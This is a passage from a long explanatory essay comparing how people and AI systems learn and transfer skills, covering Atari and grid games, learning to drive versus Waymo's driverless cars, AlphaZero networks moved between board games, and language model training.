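The researchers also had 302 people play one another at 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe, with only one round of each game. The Intuitive Gamer explained their moves better than deep search or random play in 37 of the 41 games. It also made up more than half of the best-fitting mixture of the three models for 243 of the 302 players. A new group of 314 people watched recordings of the matches and marked where the next player should move, and the Intuitive Gamer was again generally the closest to their choices. Towards the end of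 a game, models that looked further ahead did about as well, perhaps because there were fewer moves left to consider.

Most people seem to approach these games in much the same way, as one would expect if they shared a single capacity. But all of the games involve placing pieces on a grid, and Collins and colleagues based the model's rules of thumb about unbroken lines, blocking and the centre on earlier studies of such games and their own experience. The model fits people less well in games where completing a line loses. Collins and colleagues leave open whether its rules of thumb could extend to chess or Go. A chess player who takes up Go could imagine a few moves, but she would first have to learn what progress looks like in a game about surrounding territory. The model also doesn't explain how people improve.

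### Fifteen minutes of Atari

The best-known figures on how quickly people learn come from video games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) discusses Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, played for 924 hours and scored less than 10 per cent as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions came close to the tester's score, but still needed far more practice.

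Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how ordinary people learn Frostbite and three other Atari games. The researchers told them which keys to use and left them to work out the rest. People did better than random play within a minute, and in three of the four games they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. This comparison favors the beginners because it uses each person's best score so far but the tester's average. That hardly affects the contrast with software that needed hundreds of hours.

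Tsividis and colleagues then varied what people knew before they started Frostbite. People who played a version with the birds, fish and other animals blurred beyond recognition averaged 417 points in their first attempt, compared with 356 for people who played the normal version, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had read the manual averaged 1,848, and people who had watched someone else play for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Copying could explain why watching helped, but not why reading did. The researchers think both helped people build a mental model of the game, which they could use to plan.

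Lake and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which people start with "start-up software" that is present early in childhood. It includes an intuitive physics, in which objects are solid and continue to exist, and an intuitive psychology, in which other people have goals and beliefs. In their account, people then learn largely by building models of what causes what, combining familiar parts and using what they have already learned about how to learn. Lake and colleagues apply the same account to handwriting. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognize it in other handwriting, divide it into strokes and draw new versions, while a standard collection for training software contains 6,000 images of each digit.

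"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" points out that people can use their mental model of a game for goals that the game doesn't reward. Someone who has learned Frostbite could try to lose as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by only a little. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal. This flexibility is perhaps better evidence of generality than speed, since a narrow program can also be fast.

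A reviewer objected that people and DQN were not doing the same task, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of experience with related problems and DQN started with almost no prior knowledge. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was their point. People never start from scratch, whether at a new game or a first driving lesson. But if prior experience explains why people learn the game so quickly, the comparison with DQN is poor evidence that they are better at learning itself.

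### A game without familiar objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They designed a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They also made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

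| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As for empty space, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
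| Coloured blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this knowledge about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the original, people could guess the goal because they knew what keys are for.

Two broad expectations seem to matter even more: that a distinct object is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants acquire both before they can reliably recognize particular objects. By the savings measure used for transfer, the knowledge masked in the last version saves 91 per cent of the time needed to finish the game, or (20 − 1.8) / 20. The true figure may be higher, because many people gave up on that version, which led the researchers to more than double the pay.

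Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, had a smaller effect, raising the time to about three minutes. Reversing the controls also raised it to about three minutes. Physical knowledge may still be important, because a player can imagine the screen the right way up and keep using what she knows about falling.

The masked versions are also harder to look at, which could slow people down regardless of what they know. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a learning program. Most of the changes had no significant effect on it, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers suggest that its neural network had a built-in bias toward visual similarity. The check is useful but incomplete, because changes that don't slow the program may still make the screen harder for people to read.

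These findings seem to conflict with the result from the blurred version of Frostbite, where hiding the animals' identities made no difference. That is probably because knowing what an animal is helps little in that game. A player might guess that a bird is food or a danger, but in Frostbite birds push the player around, which no real bird of that size could do. The blurring also left the ice, water and igloo recognizable. Recognizing objects helps when they work in a game the way they do in real life, as with keys and doors.

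They can also reduce how much reward people collect. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, and hid rewards in the empty space around them. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Ninety games made of coloured blocks

A later study shows how quickly people learn games whose objects have no familiar meaning but still behave in an orderly way. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) had 300 people play 90 simple video games. Every object was a plain block, and the researchers assigned the colours at random for each player. People still learned most of the games in a few minutes and fewer than 1,000 actions.

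The researchers compared human players with a program called EMPA, which they had given basic notions of objects, agents and goals. EMPA assumes that objects of one colour behave alike, that some chase or avoid others, and that they affect each other only by touching. It looks for rules that explain what it has seen. It then deliberately brings together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, and uses the rules to plan ahead.

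On a measure that combined speed with the number of levels completed, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and outperformed them on about two thirds. A deep reinforcement learning program without these notions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

Tsividis and colleagues then removed parts of EMPA's procedure. When it explored mostly at random instead of seeking informative contacts, it failed many of the games. Weakening its planning also made it fail some games completely. EMPA therefore needed good exploration and planning as well as basic knowledge about objects.

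But EMPA had an advantage that people lacked. The researchers wrote the games in a special description language, and EMPA considered only rules that a simplified form of this language could express. This restriction leaves an enormous number of possible games but rules out nearly everything irrelevant. The researchers say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match the program's assumptions less closely.

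### Procedure and prior knowledge

People became about eleven times slower when Dubey and colleagues took away knowledge, and Tsividis and colleagues' program failed when they took away parts of its procedure. An invented example shows why there may be no single correct way to divide the credit for quick learning between knowledge and procedure, even with results like these.

Suppose a player has to discover which of 1,024 possible sets of rules a game follows, and prior knowledge would narrow these to 32. A careful player chooses tests that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities, while a careless one checks them one at a time.

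| | Careful player | Careless player |
|---|---|---|
| Without prior knowledge | 10 tests | about 512 tests |
| With prior knowledge | 5 tests | about 16 tests |

A careless player without the knowledge needs about 507 more tests than a careful player who has it. If the careless player gains the knowledge first, she saves 496 tests, and learning the careful procedure then saves only 11 more. If she learns the procedure first, she saves 502, and the knowledge then saves only 5 more.

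In the example, losing prior knowledge adds only five tests for the careful player but almost 500 for the careless one. People with a powerful general procedure for learning should therefore cope fairly well without their usual knowledge. In the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game, players did not. Their paths became almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. This suggests that much of what looks like a general procedure depends on already knowing what to look for.

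That evidence comes from people who each played one version once. A better test would give the same people a series of games that share an unfamiliar rule, such as objects affecting each other at a distance, and then change the rule. If their speed comes mainly from prior knowledge, they should start slowly, improve as they learn the rule, and slow down again when it changes. If it comes mainly from a general procedure, they should explore systematically from the beginning and recover quickly from the change. Researchers would also have to make sure the objects were easy to see, so that slow play caused by a hard-to-read screen wasn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

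*Reason to Play* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models learned twelve unfamiliar video games, of the same general kind as EMPA's, about as efficiently as 32 people did. These models differ from DQN in both their prior knowledge and how they work, so comparing them with DQN can't yet show which difference explains their efficiency.

People may not all use the same procedure to learn games. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the typical participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. But one game required players to find out what happened when they combined different objects. About a quarter tested the combinations systematically and learned efficiently, while 40 per cent solved fewer than two of its four levels. The short-sighted play that Collins and colleagues describe may be common to nearly everyone, while careful experimentation may be a separate method that only some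 people use without prompting.

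## Learning to drive, in people and in driverless cars

Driving allows the same kind of comparison as Atari games, but with a skill that many adults have. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun asks why people can learn to drive fairly safely with 20 hours of practice, while programs that imitate human drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours and programs that learn by trial and error need millions. He concludes that AI researchers are missing something big. IEEE.tv's *Self-Supervised Learning & World Models* (2020), the abstract of a robotics talk, gives 30 hours for learning to drive a car or land an aeroplane. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) still gave 20 hours, and asked where his Level 5 car was, meaning a car that can drive itself under all conditions.

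### Twenty hours or several years

Most learners practise for more than twenty hours. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026) cites several British studies in which new drivers reported averages of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor, plus 13 to 20 hours with family or friends, or roughly 50 to 70 hours in total. In the United States, 48 states and the District of Columbia have rules on supervised practice, according to the University of Maryland School of Law's *Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement*. Most require 40 or 50 hours, and Maine requires 70.

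Correcting the figure makes little difference to LeCun's argument, because a factor of three is tiny beside a factor of ten thousand. The meaning of "fairly safely" matters more. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, cite one of the few studies of the question, which found that most beginners learn to steer, brake and turn in about six hours. Judging what other drivers are about to do takes much longer to learn, and nobody knows how much practice it requires. Crash rates are highest just after people get their licences, fall fastest over the first six months or 1,000 miles, and then fall more slowly for years.

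*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that for every 1,000 people licensed at 16, there were 26 crashes in the first two months and about 130 in the first year. That is 13 a month in the first two months and just over 10 a month over the rest of the year. For people licensed at 18, the monthly figure fell from about 20 to 14.

Some of this fall may have little to do with skill. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), new drivers reported changes in their thrill-seeking and their feelings about being a driver, as well as in their ability. Age also matters. In Britain in 2024, 127 drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured for every billion miles they drove, compared with 25 drivers in their early fifties, though inexperience explains part of that difference.

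A person needs tens of hours to pass a driving test and probably several years to become as safe as the average driver. LeCun's comparison uses passing the test as its standard for people, while safety studies of driverless cars use the safety of the average driver.

### What a new driver already knows

A 17-year-old has spent her life watching solid objects move and guessing what other people will do. She has walked through crowds, crossed roads and sat in the back of cars. If a ball rolls into the street, she knows that a child may run after it, though no instructor has told her.

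Counting this experience greatly changes the comparison. Seventeen years at 14 waking hours a day is about 87,000 hours. An imitation program would need at least 200,000 hours, if LeCun's "hundreds of thousands" is right.

| What counts as the learner's experience | Hours | Program's hours divided by hers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving practice only | 20 | 10,000 |
| Half an hour a day as a passenger since birth | about 3,100 | about 65 |
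| All waking life | about 87,000 | about 2.3 |

None of these ratios is right. Most of her waking hours taught her nothing about roads, and riding as a passenger teaches how traffic behaves but not how the brake pedal feels. The program's hours also vary in how much they teach, since long stretches of ordinary driving are nearly identical. But the ratio can fall from 10,000 to about 2 depending on what one counts, so prior experience might explain most of the gap, as in the comparison between people and DQN.

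LeCun would accept much of this. He thinks people learn to drive quickly because they have already built a model of the world, beginning in infancy and largely by watching. His main claim is that machines lack a good way to acquire such a model. This is close to the common-learner reading, with most of the learning done before the first driving lesson. The 20 hours of practice can't test that reading, because they follow 17 years in which learning capacity and prior knowledge developed together. Dubey and colleagues could hide familiar objects from people playing a video game, but a comparable driving experiment would need adults who had never seen things move.

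### From lessons to the open road

Even within driving, people's skills carry over imperfectly. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe a dramatic rise in crash risk when learners start driving without a supervisor. They argue that learning is tied to its context, so a skill that looks secure in controlled conditions can fail in complex ones. The rise probably also reflects crashes that supervisors had been preventing.

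It is unclear how much special training helps new drivers. A British project called Driver2020 offered new and learner drivers five kinds of help, including a logbook app, and found no detectable effect on the collisions they reported in their first year. But between 3 and 16.5 per cent of people took up what they were offered, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a better test, planned in Pennsylvania. It will randomly assign 999 learners to professional lessons on the road, online training in spotting hazards, or an unrelated online course as an active control. Comparing the hazard group with the control group should show whether practice at a screen makes people safer in a car.

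Licensing rules suggest that lawmakers expect driving skill to transfer more easily between countries than between types of vehicle. Someone who moves to Britain with a foreign licence can drive there for 12 months without taking a test, and someone with an EU licence can drive for as long as it remains valid. Driving a lorry or bus requires a separate qualification. These rules are only weak evidence of transfer, since governments also want to make life convenient for new residents, and a badly driven lorry can do more damage than a badly driven car.

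### How driverless cars learn

The traditional design for driverless cars divides driving into modules. One module finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, another predicts how the vehicles and pedestrians will move, and a third plans a path. Engineers can test each module separately, but the planner receives only what the earlier modules pass on. If they reduce a wobbling cyclist to a box with a position and a speed, the planner can't take the wobble into account.

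Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that most self-driving systems still rely on hand-coded outputs of this kind and on engineered driving rules. Their company, comma.ai, favours end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to drive directly from recordings of people driving.

A well-known weakness of plain copying is that the recordings contain few examples of how to return to the middle of the lane, because human drivers mostly stay there. A network that drifts slightly to the left sees a view that was rare in its training, and may drift further. Goff and colleagues deal with this by training the network in a simulator, where its own steering determines what it sees next. One version of the simulator alters real video to show the road from a slightly different position. The other uses a world model, a second network that generates the next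 view. Both versions worked for training a driving network.

Other engineers try to give driverless cars something like the years a learner has spent as a passenger. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes a system that first trains on millions of unlabelled dashcam clips. The paper compares this training with the intuition people have about roads before they drive. GENCI, the French national computing agency, describes a project in which a model learns from more than 1,700 hours of YouTube dashcam video by predicting how each sequence will continue. A child who spent half an hour a day in cars would need about nine years to spend that many hours on the road.

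Maps provide prior knowledge more directly. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs its cars only on urban roads that it has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). The cars can therefore use a map at junctions that a visiting human driver would have to work out by sight alone.

### Moving to another city

Researchers can test what carries over by training a system in one city and running it in another. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end research model, only on recordings from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, first unchanged and then with a method that lets the model adjust itself while it runs. The error in the table is the distance between the path the model planned and the path the human driver took. The collision rate is the percentage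 of planned paths that would have hit something.

| Place | Error before adjustment (m) | Error after (m) | Collisions before (%) | Collisions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Moving the model from Boston to Singapore roughly doubled its error and raised its collision rate at least tenfold. Self-adjustment recovered between 10 and 36 per cent of the lost accuracy. The model had learned a good deal that applied in both cities, but much of its skill was specific to Boston. The move is also hard because traffic in Singapore keeps to the left.

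*RoCA* (2025) tested SparseDrive on the same move and found an error of only 0.54 metres, which an added training method reduced to 0.49. The two papers evidently trained or scored the model differently, so comparing cities within each paper is more informative than the distances themselves. These tests also compare the model's plans with recordings of someone else's driving, so its mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next.

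*CityGen* (2026) likewise describes severe losses of performance when driving systems move to new cities, where street appearance, road layout and driving behavior differ. New training helps. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a system from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of how people drive in either city. It used a reward function, a formula that scores the system's driving. The adapted versions did much better than the original did zero-shot, meaning without any training for the new city.

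The variety of the training matters too. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that data from more places helps a model in unseen cities more than a larger amount of data does. The study measured how well a model recognized complicated traffic, not how well it drove. Still, the finding fits what one would expect of people, since a driver who has practised in five towns has probably learned more about towns in general than one who has driven five times as far in a single town.

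The savings measure used for human transfer would suit this question well. An operator could publish how many miles of mapping, training and supervised testing its cars needed in each new city before they could run without a driver. If they needed a fifth as many miles in the tenth city as in the first, the savings would be 80 per cent.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was 127 million nine months earlier (CleanTechnica (2025), *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*), an average increase of about 48 million miles a quarter. After launching in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September, Waymo had commercial driverless services in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to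 its service in five areas (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo reports that its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, it reports a reduction of 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts all these crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

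Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which are about 32 per cent of the total. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent, so the adjustment doesn't explain Waymo's advantage. Waymo also excludes human crashes on freeways and allows for its cars spending more time in some parts of a city than others.

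Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, supports Waymo's findings. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results for individual cities agree less closely.

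| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

IIHS had data from few miles of driving in Austin. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The columns also cover different kinds of crashes and different periods.

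Waymo's safety record varies less between cities than percentage comparisons with human drivers suggest. Its cars' injury rate lies between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities for which the company gives figures, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Austin, where service began only in 2024, has the lowest Waymo rate. The cars' skill has evidently carried over to several new cities, but the company had prepared each one, so the figures can't show how the cars would do in a city without that preparation. In Madrid, where Waymo plans to open in 2027, human drivers will first map the streets and specialists will run tests, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

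A crash rate also doesn't measure how often a car gets stuck or needs help from remote staff. San Francisco officials worry about stalled cars that police or firefighters sometimes have to deal with, and federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses (Liberal.gr's *Waymo*). Other companies are harder to assess because, as IIHS points out, companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

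All of these cars are at Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision but work only under certain conditions. Level 5 cars do not exist, so LeCun's question from April still applies. On mapped city streets, however, crash figures now suggest that driverless cars are more reliable than human drivers, contrary to an older claim from his laboratory. In 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* described the best driving systems as falling short of people's ability to drive reliably.

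### Why the cars came late

Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, told Tech Monitor that in 2016 he had wondered why Elon Musk and others were "declaring victory on self-driving cars". Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, and took six more years to reach 13 metropolitan areas. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if growth continued at the same rate, but in March 2026 it was giving 500,000 a week.

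Larson blamed a lack of generality. About five years after those claims, he said the cars had met obstacles that their AI systems couldn't overcome. His examples were driving systems that mistook a school bus for a snowplough and a turning truck for an overpass. He thought machines lacked abduction, the ability to guess at an explanation using an understanding of causes. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Tech Monitor that the question had "almost nothing to do with general intelligence". He thought useful driverless cars could arrive rather soon if cities made their streets easier to navigate and lawmakers removed liability from drivers and manufacturers, though he did not recommend these changes.

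Later events fit neither account very well. Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, and cities did not have to rebuild the streets first, although detailed maps give the cars some of the help that Togelius expected from simpler streets. Larson was describing the systems of his day, and later driving systems have overcome many of the obstacles he described without anyone building general AI.

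Rare events and missing generality overlap as explanations for the difficulties of driverless cars, though the first is often offered as an alternative to the second. GENCI's examples of rare events are a pedestrian darting out between cars and a vehicle driving the wrong way, which seldom appear in training data. Such events are a special problem only for a driver that handles unpractised situations badly. A new human driver has probably never met a car coming the wrong way either, but she understands at once what it means. Waymo seems to have reduced the number of situations that are new to its cars by driving more miles, using maps and restricting the area where they operate. This preparation substitutes for generality, but it takes years.

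Safety standards would have caused a delay even if the cars had learned as quickly as people. Human drivers on comparable roads have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone. By a standard statistical rule, a car with no such crashes in *n* miles has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is safer than people, it must therefore drive

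3 / 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

without a single serious crash. On Waymo's reckoning of how far people drive, that is about 17 driving lifetimes. A teenager has to prove nothing of the kind. She takes a short test, and society then accepts that she will be unusually dangerous for a while. If regulators and the public had accepted driverless cars that were only as safe as new drivers, companies might have put them on the road much earlier.

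Cost probably explains why the service is small better than it explains when it arrived. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors, and each new city needs preparation. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but also that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week, a rate of about 26 million a year, compared with Uber's 13.5 billion trips in 2025.

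The delay is therefore weak evidence for the generalization faculty hypothesis. Optimists in 2016 may well have underestimated how much human drivers rely on general knowledge when something odd happens, as the hypothesis suggests. But companies later used specialized systems to achieve a lower crash rate than human drivers on mapped streets, so driving there does not require a general faculty. Driving on any road in the world without preparation might still require one.

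## Experiments on transfer between tasks in software

Driving networks lose some of their skill when used in a new city, but recordings of traffic make it hard to tell what carried over. Board games allow a cleaner test, because researchers can start a network from random values and know exactly what it was trained on. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

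### One method and three networks

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the forecasts closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the search's choices. This improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

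AlphaZero started with random weights and was given only the rules. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program, after eight. Training was this quick because 5,000 specialized processors were generating games at once. Four hours of training therefore used 20,000 processor-hours, which would take more than two years on one processor.

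Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network from scratch for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi network can't play Go well. The input and output layers also differ between games, so a shogi network would need modification before it could be used for Go.

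AlphaZero is therefore close to what the common-learner reading describes. Years of playing chess might help a person learn Go faster, but AlphaZero's chess training could not have helped it learn Go, because its Go network was never trained on chess. AlphaZero had a general learning method but no transferable skill, and Deep Blue had neither.

AlphaZero's method was general only within limits. It needed the exact rules of each game to look ahead and play millions of games against itself, and no such rules exist for how a cyclist will behave at a junction.

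### Moving a network to another game

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-like networks on one game, copied the weights into a network for another game, and measured how well the second network played. Silver and colleagues had not tried this.

The first difficulty was that games have different boards, pieces and moves. Soemers and colleagues used Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of games in a common format. It represents a position as a stack of grids called channels. One channel might mark the squares that hold the first player's pieces, and another the square of the last move. The networks apply the same weights to every small patch of the board, so a network trained on a small board also works on a large one.

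The researchers transferred a network to a new game by matching channels that had the same meaning in both games and copying the corresponding weights. They matched pieces by name where they could, and otherwise by how similar their rules were. If a channel in the new game had no counterpart, they set its weights to zero, or to ordinary starting values if the network would be trained further.

Moves needed a similar arrangement. In placement games such as Go and Hex, a player only chooses where to put a piece, so one channel covers all ordinary moves. In movement games such as shogi, a move also has a starting square. Ludii sorts these moves into 49 channels, one for each combination of seven categories of horizontal distance and seven of vertical distance. When a network went from a placement game to a movement game, the researchers copied its one channel 49 times. When a network went the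 other way, almost nothing it had learned about moves could carry over. Human players don't have this problem, since a chess player new to Go understands at once that placing a stone is a move.

Each network trained for 20 hours on its first game. The researchers then had it play the new game 300 times against a network that had trained on it for 20 hours. They did this zero-shot, meaning with no practice at the new game, and again after 20 hours of practice. A score of 50 per cent after practice means that the earlier training made no difference. For the last column of the table, the researchers repeated the experiment with equally large hidden layers in the competing networks.

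| First game → new game | Zero-shot | After 20 hours | After 20 hours, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minishogi → Shogi | 97% | 87% | 65% |
| Shogi → Minishogi | 0% | 36% | 46% |
| Gomoku → Connect6 | 37% | 95% | 93% |
| Squava → Connect6 | 16% | 94% | 41% |
| Connect6 → Gomoku | 2% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagonal Hex → Hex (11×11) | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| Diagonal Hex → Hex (13×13) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most zero-shot scores between distinct games were close to zero. The strongest exception was a network trained on minishogi, a small version of shogi, and tested on the full game. Gomoku and Connect6 are also closely related, since players of both try to make a line of pieces.

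The 97 per cent for shogi is less impressive given that a network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game, scored 53 per cent at full shogi without practising it. The opponent was probably weak because 20 hours was too little to learn shogi properly. Networks trained directly on large boards seem to have the same problem. A network trained on 9×9 Hex won every game on a 19×19 board against one trained there directly, probably because it had completed far more training, since games on small boards are quicker.

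The transfer is still real. Practising on a small board is useful when practice on a large one is slow, and the savings measure is meant to capture the time saved. But high scores may show only that the transferred network was better than a beginner.

Zero-shot scores can also understate what a network has learned. In misère Hex, the player who connects two sides of the board loses. A network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex scored zero at this game, as expected, because it was still trying to connect its sides. After 20 hours of training on misère Hex, it scored 98 per cent. Knowing which moves lead to a connection is very useful for avoiding one once training has reversed the goal.

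The last two columns of the table also differ enough to be a concern. Squava appeared to help greatly with Connect6, but seemed to hurt slightly once the researchers made the networks the same size. Each figure appears to rest on a single training run, so luck as well as network size may explain some of these changes. Gomoku's help with Connect6 hardly changed, which makes it better evidence of transfer.

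### Worse than starting from nothing

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training leaves a learner worse at a new task than it would have been without that training. Training on Diagonal Hex had this effect on some networks. Only diagonal connections count in that game, while only orthogonal ones count in the ordinary games. On a 13×13 board, a network that had learned Diagonal Hex lost every match at ordinary Hex, even after practising it for 20 hours.

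Soemers and colleagues suggest that the networks' predictions of the result may also have been a problem. Ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex. A network that predicts ties evaluates positions poorly at first, chooses poor moves, and then trains on the bad games it has produced. A person who found her old habits useless could deliberately ignore them, but these networks had no separate procedure for doing that.

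A network could transfer well from Gomoku to Connect6 and still forget much of its skill at Gomoku. Training on a new task changes weights that the old task may also depend on, and nothing keeps the old skill intact unless the training includes examples of the old task.

Engineers can reduce forgetting by training a network on many tasks at once. DeepMind's Gato (2022), a well-known early example, used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. This removed the need for a separate network for each task, but it wasn't in itself evidence of transfer, because one network can hold several skills that don't help one another. To test for transfer, researchers have to compare joint training with training on a single task.

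### How one language model does many tasks

Language models reach their wide range of tasks without a separate lesson for each. Their main training, called pretraining, works roughly as follows.

1. Engineers collect a huge amount of text and divide it into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.
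4. The network repeats this over the whole collection, which includes translations, computer programs, recipes, proofs and records of chess games.

Predicting text well requires many different skills. Completing "the French for dog is" takes some French, completing a worked sum takes arithmetic, and predicting the next move in a written chess game takes some chess. The network learns all of these skills with the same weights, though nobody has labelled them as separate tasks. Engineers then usually train it further to follow instructions, and a user can present almost any task as text to continue.

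A model can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it. Given the prompt "lamp → pmal, desk → ksed, river →", a capable model will continue with "revir". The examples affect the model's calculations for that prompt but don't change its weights, so they have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them.

Much of this apparently quick learning may depend on prior knowledge, as with people learning video games. The examples may mostly help the model work out which of many familiar patterns the user wants. Three examples would be little help to a person or a model that had never seen reversed words or any other kind of reversal.

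Lasting learning requires a change that remains after the prompt is gone. A person who spends an evening learning Go will still know some of it the next day, but a language model given the rules in a prompt will start its next conversation without them unless its harness, the software around the model, has saved notes and supplies them again.

Notes can help within a long task. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. With a simple harness that showed the model the conversation so far, its score levelled off at around 11 per cent of the maximum, however much it reasoned. With a harness that kept a compact record of plans and landmarks, it scored 15.8 per cent. But that harness also gave advice about each floor of the game, and each setting had only five games. Even if the notes produced the whole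 gain, they did not change the model's weights, so the model would be no better at Craftax without them.

### Training on mathematics

Changing a model's weights has a more lasting effect, whether helpful or harmful. Engineers often continue a language model's training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and becomes more likely to write the kinds of responses that led to right answers. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers.

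Training models in mathematics has had mixed effects on their other reasoning skills, though it should improve all of them if reasoning were a single skill. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), two models trained on different mathematical data raised their average score on puzzles from 9 per cent to 24 and 21 per cent. Both also improved at mathematics, but the same kind of training made models worse at writing code. The paper attributes this decline to differences in the reasoning that code requires. It is an example of forgetting, or at least of training that improves one skill while weakening another.

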